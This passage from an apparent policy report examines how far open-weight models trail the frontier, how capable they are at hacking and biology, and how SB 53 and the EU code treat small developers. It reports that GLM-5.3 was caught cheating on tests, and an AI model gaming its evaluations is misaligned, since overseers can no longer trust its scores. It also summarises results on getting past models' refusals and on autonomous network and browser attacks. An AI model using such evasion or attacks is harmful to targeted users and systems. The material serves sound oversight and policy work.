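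METR's rule about four times the effective compute might miss such a jump, because the extra training can take much less compute than the original run. A firm could count the improvement as an increase in effective compute, but it would have to measure the improvement first. The Frontier Model Forum suggests reassessing a model after a twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in the relevant capabilities. This rule tracks the danger more directly but is harder to apply, since nobody can say what score would represent twice the capability of a 44% score.

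For a firm still on light duties, the best protection is the template's requirement to test during development and before release, because a quick benchmark would have caught R1's improvement before the public got the model. The six-month rule is only a backstop. The EU code has a stricter rule for models already on the market: if further training, new tools or more computing per answer would materially change what a model can do, the developer must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. A pre-frontier firm can apply this rule to its quick tests with almost no extra work, by running them after every phase of training and whenever it gives the model a new tool.

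## How dangerous models behind the frontier are

Light duties for a firm behind the frontier are safe only if its models are less dangerous as well as less capable. In 2026, government testers in the United States and Britain examined several of the strongest models from trailing developers. All the models were Chinese, and all were open-weight or about to be. The testers focused most on hacking and much less on biology.

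A start-up's own first model would probably be weaker than any of these. But the start-up could download one of them and build on it, so almost any firm can reach their level without training a large model.

### Four months behind, or eight

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, estimates a model's ability roughly as an examiner estimates a student's. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the test results, then checks when an American model first had the same ability. The lag is the time between the two models' releases.

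CAISI (2026) used this method to give DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so on a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The closest match to DeepSeek's model was GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

DeepSeek's own benchmarks put the model only about two months behind the frontier. CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy because CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public. A small gap helps DeepSeek market its model. But a firm deciding when its light duties should end is safer overrating its model than underrating it, because it would then take on fuller duties too early rather than too late.

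GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was closer to the leaders. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. In the UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, but on longer simulated attacks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The paper therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

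Epoch AI, the research group behind the four-month estimate for open models, has its own index of general ability. Its *Open-weight models* gives an earlier average lag of three months, from October 2025. The gap was wider for hacking alone. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, scored level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

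| Tester | Model | Ability tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields combined | About 8 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several fields combined | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General index | 4 on average |
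| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, since the same model can be five months behind on short tasks and eight months behind overall. The same lag in months can also mean different gaps in capability. Epoch AI's average gap of four months corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI took roughly eight months to get from one to the other. When the leaders improve in jumps, a follower can be only a few months behind and still be much weaker. All of these estimates compare released models, so they also leave out any stronger models that leading companies have not released.

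The lag may depend on how followers catch up. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report hostile to Chinese developers, argues that much of their apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. If so, a firm that trains without such help could be further behind than these figures suggest, and American companies could lengthen the lag by making extraction harder.

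### Attacks on browsers and networks

How far behind a model looks depends heavily on the kind of task. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and its rivals the tests below. It ran the American models without their outer filters so that refusals would not hide what they could do.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (build attacks on a browser component) | Not tested | 21% | 38% | 41% | 57% |
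| CTF-Archive Diamond (difficult hacking puzzles) | 32% (estimate) | 39% | 48% | 71% | 66% |
| PortBench (rewrite software in another language) | 44% | 42% | 61% | 78% | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 90% | 91% | 91% | 96% | 93% |

GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.8 on the science questions but scores little more than half as much on ExploitBench. A small firm that compared its model with the leading ones only on exam questions would learn almost nothing about how far behind it was in hacking.

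Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came a month after GLM-5.2 and was better at hacking. CAISI and the UK institute jointly tested it before Moonshot's planned release of the weights. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same comparison (GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's earlier report). But it never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

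The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step exercise that takes a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between 28 and 29 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone has given it access. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a path for the attacker, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

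This was a large change in a short time. In November 2025 CAISI had judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics.

GLM-5.3 followed in August 2026. Z.ai held back its weights on safety grounds, with a planned delay of two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Researchers at Epoch AI later tested the model on Firefox, whose developer, Mozilla, publishes some security fixes before users receive them. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the published fixes and built working attacks on six recent releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) write in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that a user could lose passwords to such an attack just by loading a web page.

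This is the clearest evidence that a model can be half a year behind the frontier and still be dangerous. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular caught the model cheating, so some caution about its scores is reasonable. But a working attack on a browser is hard to dismiss as a testing artefact, and Irregular also saw the model succeed at multi-stage attacks.

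### Safeguards on weaker models

A weaker model may also have weaker protection against misuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI sent it, even when testers used publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks without stating a malicious purpose, so criminals might avoid refusals by leaving out their motives.

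SaferAI similarly found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or biology tasks with possible harmful uses that it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In the joint government test, Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting attacks.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, so its researchers are not neutral, but their finding fits the government tests of GLM-5.2.

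CAISI measured how readily GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results are evidence of how willing the model is to help, not of how useful its help would be.

GLM-5.2 did well in one respect. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried could hijack it, which means using a malicious email or document to trick it into working for an attacker. A developer behind the frontier can evidently do good security work. Users have good reason to keep that protection because hijacking harms them, but someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can remove its refusals. CAISI therefore treats its refusal results as a minimum for how easy misuse would be.

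### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on biology comes from the 2025 trial with 153 novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). All the novices could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

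Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% against 55%), and more of them reached almost every intermediate step. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA and materials to use, and novices had little chance of noticing.

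With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

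The trial is moderately reassuring about trailing firms. GPT-5 became available to the novices two weeks before the trial ended, and CAISI rates DeepSeek V4 Pro as about equal to GPT-5 overall. A model weaker than these probably gives an untrained person modest help at most. But CAISI's rating does not cover practical laboratory advice, and a model with special training in biology could be more useful than its general score suggests.

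The reassurance is also temporary. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 was already about level with GPT-5.2, which is newer than any model in the trial. Models that make fewer mistakes about DNA would remove one of the novices' main obstacles. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and they did not test people with more training or AI agents connected to laboratory equipment. However, a real attacker would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the novices did not have to do.

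### When an alarming ability spreads

If the best closed models first show a dangerous ability in December 2026, open-weight models should have it roughly between April and August 2027, based on estimated lags of four to eight months. Any firm can then build on it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer match the frontier within about a year, so they would have the ability around the end of 2027.

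Mythos Preview is a useful check on this timetable. It was released in April 2026, as was GPT-5.5, and the two models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK institute had seen. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. By the same arithmetic, open models would reach that standard between August and December. GLM-5.3 appeared in August, and Anthropic considers it, like Mythos Preview, strong at building complete attacks on its own. But Barry's estimate puts it level with the closed models of around January or February, before the jump. The public therefore had some of the abilities that caused alarm in April within about four months, but the full ability probably took longer to arrive.

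In August 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated when six well-funded new laboratories would first have a frontier model, and its forecast gives a very different impression.

| Laboratory | Median forecast | Range (10th to 90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines Lab | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
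| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

For three of the six, the median date is in the mid to late 2030s. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* links these late dates to what the three are building. Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs reject the usual reliance on large language models, so their progress may not show up in today's rankings, and FutureSearch expects Discovery Loop to use other companies' frontier models more than make its own. All six also have far less computing power and money than the leaders. The largest forecast for any of them is about 0.9 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2028, while OpenAI's main building programme is heading for ten gigawatts. Reflection AI's first model scored 30 on a public index where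 fifth place required 54.

These dates are a poor guide to when the laboratories' models will become dangerous. FutureSearch counts a model as frontier if it ranks in the top five or, when a laboratory does not release its models, if reporting and expert assessment credibly place it in that class. A laboratory could therefore pass the level of Mythos Preview years before 2031 and still not reach the frontier because the leaders had advanced further. Ineffable Intelligence or AMI Labs might also build something powerful that the rankings miss.

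The ranges matter more for planning than the medians. FutureSearch gives Safe Superintelligence about a one in ten chance of reaching the frontier by November 2027, less than a year away. A lab with those odds can't wait until 2030 to arrange evaluators and security.

### Whether one more model adds danger

Suppose a small company is about to publish a model that is slightly worse at hacking than GLM-5.3. The company could reason that its model can help someone break into a browser, so it needs the same safeguards as a leading developer whose model has that ability. METR's fixed limits follow this reasoning. Or the company could point out that criminals already have GLM-5.3, which is the argument behind DeepSeek's lowest tier.

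The tests support the company's excuse only if its model is worse than what people can already download, not just behind the frontier. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were both months behind the closed models, but each was probably the best open model for hacking when its weights came out, so each gave attackers something new. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.ai's two weeks of checks with selected security partners. These gave defenders a short head start, but the weights have been public ever since.

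A low price can also make a model more dangerous. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make 38 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's model does not get as far, and repeating an attack that it cannot complete achieves nothing. But a cheap model might do more damage than a more capable one when there are many poorly defended targets.

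The two arguments also lead to different policies over time. A limit tied to the best open model loosens every few months, as with DeepSeek's tiers. A fixed limit doesn't loosen, but it makes a small firm pay for precautions that its customers can avoid by downloading a competitor's model. For hacking, the test results support a compromise in which a firm has light duties if its model is worse than a freely available one at every dangerous task and is no cheaper to misuse. Otherwise, the firm has full duties.

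A small firm could make much of that comparison itself. ExploitBench is public, and CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated about three weeks after the model's release. The comparison is harder to make in biology. Hong and colleagues compared AI models with the internet, so they measured how much a model helps in absolute terms. To measure what a new model adds, researchers would have to give it to one group of novices and the best open model to another. With success rates near 5%, they would need far more than 153 people.

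## What the law asks of small developers and what it offers them

California and the European Union both require some developers to write a safety framework, but they treat small developers differently. California exempts developers with low revenue, however capable their models are. The EU's rules cover any developer with a sufficiently capable model, though small companies get lighter paperwork.

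Many firms behind the frontier have no obligations under either set of rules. Magic's larger training run in 2026, for example, reached 15% of the EU's threshold and 1.5% of California's. The choice between the two approaches matters most for firms that are catching up quickly, especially well-funded new laboratories.

### California's two tests

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically about frontier AI.

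A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a general-purpose model that will use more than 10^26 FLOP. Later fine-tuning counts towards that total, according to *California SB 53*, a guide by the law firm Nelson Mullins. A frontier developer is "large" if its revenue in the previous calendar year was above 500 million dollars.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from that September, sets out what each group must do.

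| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, follow it, review it every year and explain any major change within 30 days |
| Report on each new model | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
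| Models used inside the company | No duty | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The same |
| Staff who raise concerns | No retaliation | The same, plus an anonymous reporting channel |
| Fine | None stated | Up to 1 million dollars per violation |

The report that smaller frontier developers must publish does not have to cover danger, and an ordinary product page could meet the requirement. The clause on fines mentions only large developers, so a smaller one that skipped the report would apparently face no civil penalty. Its staff do have some protection, because an employer that punishes someone for reporting a catastrophic risk must prove that it would have done the same anyway.

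SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and then to do what they said. It sets no particular safety standard even for them, so the cost of complying depends heavily on how much a company promises.

### How the revenue test grew

SB 53 originally had no revenue test. The table shows who would have needed a written safety plan under each version, starting with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

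| Version | Developers that needed a safety plan |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Those with a model above 10^26 FLOP that cost more than 100 million dollars to train |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | Those with a model above 10^26 FLOP |
| Amendments agreed for the hearing of 16 July 2025 | The same, if annual revenue was above 100 million dollars |
| SB 53, 5 September 2025 | The same, if annual revenue was above 500 million dollars |

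In its July analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that the first revenue test was meant "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own proposal. The committee also cited a report by a working group of academics and policy experts, which Newsom had commissioned after his veto. The report called training compute an imperfect way to decide whom to regulate, but it also advised against ordinary company-level measures, which include revenue.

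By September the limit was five times higher. The Assembly committee listed the increase among several changes made in response to the bill's opponents, including the removal of independent audits and a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The September version also created the lower tier of duties, so frontier developers with modest revenue still had some obligations.

The July version required the state's Attorney General to alert the Legislature if "less well-resourced developers, or developers significantly behind the frontier" might create a substantial catastrophic risk, and to propose a way of managing it. The September analysis does not list this duty. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

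### A laboratory with two billion dollars and no sales

Suppose a laboratory with 60 staff has raised 2 billion dollars, as Reflection AI had in October 2025, and has sold nothing. In March 2027 it starts training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which immediately makes it a frontier developer. It releases the model in September 2027 and takes in 300 million dollars by the end of that year and 900 million in 2028.

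Investors' money is not revenue, so the laboratory is not "large" in 2027. It is not large in 2028 either, because the test uses the previous year's revenue, which was 300 million dollars. It does not have to publish a framework until January 2029, 22 months after training began and 16 months after the release. If open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, anyone could download an equally capable model well before the laboratory had to explain how it tested its own.

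The laboratory would have even fewer obligations if it did not release the model. Developers must publish the short report only when they release a model, and only large developers must send summaries about internal use to the state. A laboratory without sales could therefore train one of the strongest models in the world and use it for its own AI research without telling California anything about the model's risks, unless a serious incident occurred.

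The law counts affiliates' revenue, so if a retailer with a billion dollars in sales owned the same laboratory, the framework would be due from the start, even though the danger from the model would be the same.

The revenue test also probably doesn't protect anyone who needs protecting. Magic paid about 4 million dollars for its run of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At that price, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about 270 million dollars. The known items in a year's safety budget for a laboratory of 60 people came to less than 3% of that. The budget left out the cost of strong security, but SB 53 only requires a company to describe its security practices. A start-up that can't afford a framework can't afford the training run either, so the compute test already excuses it. This could change if computing becomes much cheaper.

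### What the EU relaxes for small companies

In the EU, the same laboratory would need its framework almost two years earlier. A company has two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. Under the code of practice (as reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute), it must approve its framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release. If the laboratory had signed the code and planned to sell its model in the EU, it would therefore need a framework by mid-May 2027, regardless of its revenue.

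The code does make several allowances for SMEs and SMCs:

- They may give less detail in the report on each model, "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints".
- They may be exempt from some reporting commitments, although the code does not specify which.
- They may ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluations and with monitoring a model after release. The office may help but doesn't have to.
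- They may put one board member in charge of oversight instead of a committee, and the board can check the company's risk management itself, without an internal audit team.

The wording for small companies also leaves out the rule that the executive who monitors risk must not run research or products, so a founder might be able to hold both jobs. The company would save a salary but lose the person best placed to object to a launch.

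None of these allowances reduces the testing, safeguards or security that a dangerous model needs, because under the code duties should be proportionate to risk. A small company therefore saves mostly on paperwork, while qualified evaluators, computing and security cost as much as before. A developer of any size can skip some of the work if its model is no riskier than an older, acceptable one.

Europe's definition of a small company, like California's revenue test, does not count money from investors. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), a guide from the app developers' trade association ACT, gives the limits for an SMC as 750 employees and 150 million euros of turnover. The laboratory with 2 billion dollars and no sales would therefore seem to qualify for help meant for small firms. This is less serious in Europe, because the laboratory would still have to test its model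 and write a framework.

In July 2026, the EU extended its relief to small mid-cap companies (SMCs) through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, SMCs play a vital role in the economy and tend to grow faster than small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The benefits ACT lists for SMCs include simpler technical documentation, lighter quality management rules and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision. These measures mainly help companies that make high-risk AI products, such as medical software, and do little for a firm that has to write a safety framework for a general-purpose model.

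Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Signing the code is the most practical way to comply, but it does not bring full legal certainty. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated to October 2026) notes that only official harmonised standards give a company a presumption that it has complied. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. A large company can pay lawyers to manage that uncertainty more easily than a start-up can.

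### An old threshold and hundreds of models

The drafters wrote the code's safety rules for only 5 to 15 companies because the act defines systemic risk in terms of abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But they also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years.

At Magic's price per operation, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 27 million dollars, which many start-ups could raise. Some of them would then have to produce a full safety framework for a model that nobody considers advanced. The drafters urged the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability, and give developers a fast and reliable way to argue that their model does not belong in the category.

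The Commission has clearly done only the last of these, and it is hard to tell how fast or reliable the process is. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer above the threshold may contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's capabilities do not justify it. A firm that has run cheap benchmarks since its first model would already have some of that evidence and would not have to start testing when a delay would hurt it most.

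Progress on revising the threshold has been slow. The Commission can change it without a new law, and Article 51 of the act (ai-act-law.eu) obliges it to do so when technical progress makes this necessary. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold by July 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also supported a revision.

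*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported in February that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later the Commission still had not committed to a change, and observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). No later decision to raise it is publicly known.

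Raising the threshold would spare small firms with unremarkable models, but it would also exempt more efficient models that are dangerous. The act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of business users. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to models it has missed. California's law has no such mechanism, so a developer below 10^26 FLOP has no duties under it. The state only encourages developers to report serious incidents involving weaker models.

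### New York, South Korea and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, covered developers that had spent at least 100 million dollars on computing, whatever their revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that this could cover different companies from SB 53. New York's test would have covered the laboratory in the example, whose training run would cost more than 500 million dollars at Magic's price. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the revenue test of 500 million dollars.

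South Korea's AI Basic Act uses training compute to determine which powerful systems are subject to its strictest safety duties, with no exemption based on revenue. Smaller firms instead get priority for government support.

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for one, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. OpenAI would require yearly outside audits only of "large frontier developers" and says federal rules should not create unnecessary barriers for start-ups. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on the blueprint, Khan (2026) objects that OpenAI asserts this protection without setting out how it would work. The blueprint does not define the threshold for a "large" developer or settle who pays for compliance.

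### Whether to count revenue or danger

The main argument for exempting small companies is that the fixed costs of compliance take a far larger share of a start-up's money than of Google's. Khan compares audits and tests before release to a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier market. If these requirements cost too much, the companies already in that market face less competition.

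Anthropic used a related argument when it supported SB 53. It told the Assembly committee that smaller companies were "less likely to develop powerful models" and should not bear unnecessary burdens. Anthropic's revenue is far above the limit, so it was endorsing an exemption for possible competitors. But this claim about likelihood is weakest for frontier developers below the limit, since they have by definition trained a very large model.

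The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, disagreed, writing that the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size", because a small company can build a model as dangerous as a large company's. These groups represent established businesses and wanted several other changes to the bill, so they had an interest in making this argument. But the governor's working group reached much the same conclusion, warning that company-level thresholds could miss important developers while covering big firms from other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

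Newsom had made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test. He may have found this acceptable because SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have, but his earlier objection still applies.

The Assembly committee replied, correctly, that every frontier developer still has basic duties. The duty to report incidents could be valuable, but an incident report comes after the harm, and the basic report on a new model leaves out its risks.

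Removing the revenue test would probably not have brought DeepSeek's model under California's law, although both the trade groups and the working group used DeepSeek as their example. Magic's figures imply that the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and further training would have had to raise that total 13-fold to reach the law's threshold. A legislature worried about such models needs a legal test based on what they can do, or a power like the Commission's to designate them one by one.

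Capability tests have a drawback too, because a company can't be sure of the result before it trains the model. Revenue is easier to plan around, since a company knows each January whether it was above the limit. The July version of SB 53 required the Attorney General to consider how early and how easily a developer could tell that the rules would cover it. That favours revenue over capability tests, but the amount a company spends on computing, which New York's first version used, is just as easy to know in advance and much more closely related to the risk.

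The strongest argument against the revenue test is that it takes effect too late. In the worked example, the laboratory would have no legal reason to recruit evaluators or secure its computers until its model had been on sale for over a year. A sensible laboratory would start preparing when it saw its sales growing, but sales come after the release, when the weights may already be public.

The argument about fixed costs is much stronger for a poor firm with an unremarkable model just above 10^25 FLOP. The EU's allowances do not solve its problem, because the firm must still do the most expensive work. A higher threshold or a quick way to contest the classification would help it more than permission to write a shorter report.

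California's Department of Technology is due to make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027. It may propose using measures of capability instead of compute or revenue, but only the Legislature can adopt its proposals.

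## Help from governments, universities, non-profits and larger companies

The law does not require most firms behind the frontier to have a safety framework, so help with one is usually voluntary. Plenty of written guidance is available, nearly all of it free, though its writers mostly had the leading companies in mind. A start-up will find it much harder to get someone to test its model, give it access to a sensitive benchmark or share the cost of security.

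### Guidance and software from governments

The earliest official guide is the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023). It describes nine practices, including testing models, protecting weights, letting outsiders report flaws and checking training data for dangerous material. It advises companies to word each threshold so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed it. It also suggests setting a lower "buffer" threshold, so that a company acts before its model reaches the actual one.

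Anyone can use this advice, but the government wrote it for "a very small number of AI organisations". It warned that setting thresholds in this way was "not designed for lower capability or non-frontier AI systems". A small company can check its training data and set up an address for reporting flaws at little cost, but a firm behind the frontier could easily conclude from these statements that none of the guide applied to it.

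The 2025 survey by Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is closer to a manual, but it came out only five days before the signatories' frameworks were due.

British guidance has reached at least one trailing developer without a framework of its own, Z.ai. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues (five people from Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, and three from Z.ai) published a guide to managing the risks of open-weight models. Its chapter on safeguards cites AISI's 2025 article on the same subject eight times. The citations are evidence that Z.ai staff used the advice in writing the guide, but not that Z.ai changed how it builds its models.

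Chinese developers also have guidance from TC260, their country's main AI standards body. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the September 2025 version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and includes a way to categorise and grade risks. TC260 issued a third version in September 2026. The guidance is not binding, but some companies, such as Z.ai, defer to official guidance, according to the Future of Life Institute. It might affect these companies' willingness to manage risks as well as their knowledge of how to do so.

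AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for building and running tests of language models, along with many ready-made tests, so a firm's engineers don't have to write that code themselves. Firms still have to pay for the computing that the tests use and work out what the scores mean. The Shanghai AI Laboratory listed Inspect in the references of its 2025 risk report, so the software is known beyond Britain's usual partners.

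South Korea, Japan, Singapore and India have their own AI safety institutes. Japan's institute publishes guides to evaluating models and testing them with simulated attacks. Singapore offers free testing software, and India's institute spreads its research across universities. Much of the Japanese and Singaporean material is about ordinary products and harms such as bias, false information and leaks of private data. South Korea's institute has the clearest link to a firm in this group, as Naver names it as a partner, but Naver's framework no longer covers severe risks. There is no public record of any of the four institutes helping a domestic developer write a framework for severe risks.

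### Official testing, advice and computing

Government testers could remove several obstacles, because they have specialists, computing power and sometimes secret information. But they choose the models that worry them most. CAISI (2026) tested GLM-5.2, which it judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, but finished 22 days after the release. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot's planned release of the weights. A start-up with an unremarkable model would be unlikely to get a test either before or after release.

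If such a start-up builds a product on another company's model, it can still use official tests of that model, like CAISI's hacking results for GLM-5.2, as a free baseline for the product.

The EU's AI Office mainly offers advice. It runs a taskforce for companies that have signed the code of practice, and small companies may ask the office for help with outside evaluations and monitoring. Unlike the industry's own group, the taskforce doesn't require members to have a frontier model. But there is no public record of a small developer using the AI Office's help to write a safety framework.

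The European Commission was also lenient with signatories in the first year. From August 2025, if a company did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and help it to comply. This was useful to companies still learning how to do the work, but it ended on 2 August 2026. A laboratory whose first model passes the EU's threshold in 2027 will not get this leniency, although it may need it more than the established companies did.

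California may eventually offer computing power through CalCompute, a public computing cluster. SB 53 provides for a consortium to design the cluster and report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027. The plan depends on funding from the Legislature, and it is not settled whether a start-up could use the cluster to test a model for dangerous abilities.

A strong objection to general computing subsidies is that they speed up new competitors, each of which could release something dangerous. The chips that test a model can also train one. The objection is much weaker for credits that a firm can spend only on tests. At the prices quoted earlier, about $95,000 would cover eight passes through nine agent benchmarks and one expensive pass through 78 cybersecurity tasks. That is less than 3% of what Magic spent on its larger training run in 2026, so even a firm that misused the money could do little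 training with it.

Advice on elicitation is harder to separate from help with the product, because a firm that learns to draw out its model's full ability for a test can use the same methods to improve what it sells. An adviser can reduce this problem by running the test for the firm, though that takes more of the adviser's time than giving it instructions.

### Templates for safety cases

A safety framework applies to all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case is an argument that one system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by researchers at GovAI, recommends that governments carry out or fund supporting research, such as templates and case studies, to lower companies' costs.

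The paper sketches a four-part safety case. The table shows it beside a version that a firm behind the frontier might write. The second version is an illustration, not a recommendation from the paper.

| Part | Sketch in the GovAI paper | Possible version for a firm behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A model trained with 10^26 FLOP and offered online, with an allowance for a year of better tools and prompting | The current model, offered online with its weights kept private, for one year or until further training |
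| Objective | A chance below 1 in 10 million a year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more | No meaningful help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks |
| Argument | The model does not cross any of a set of limits on dangerous abilities | The model is weaker in each dangerous area than another model that testers found to be below the limits |
| Evidence | A risk report, expert advice, test results, attacks by outside testers and a forecast | Benchmark scores, the other model's test report and a review by a biologist |

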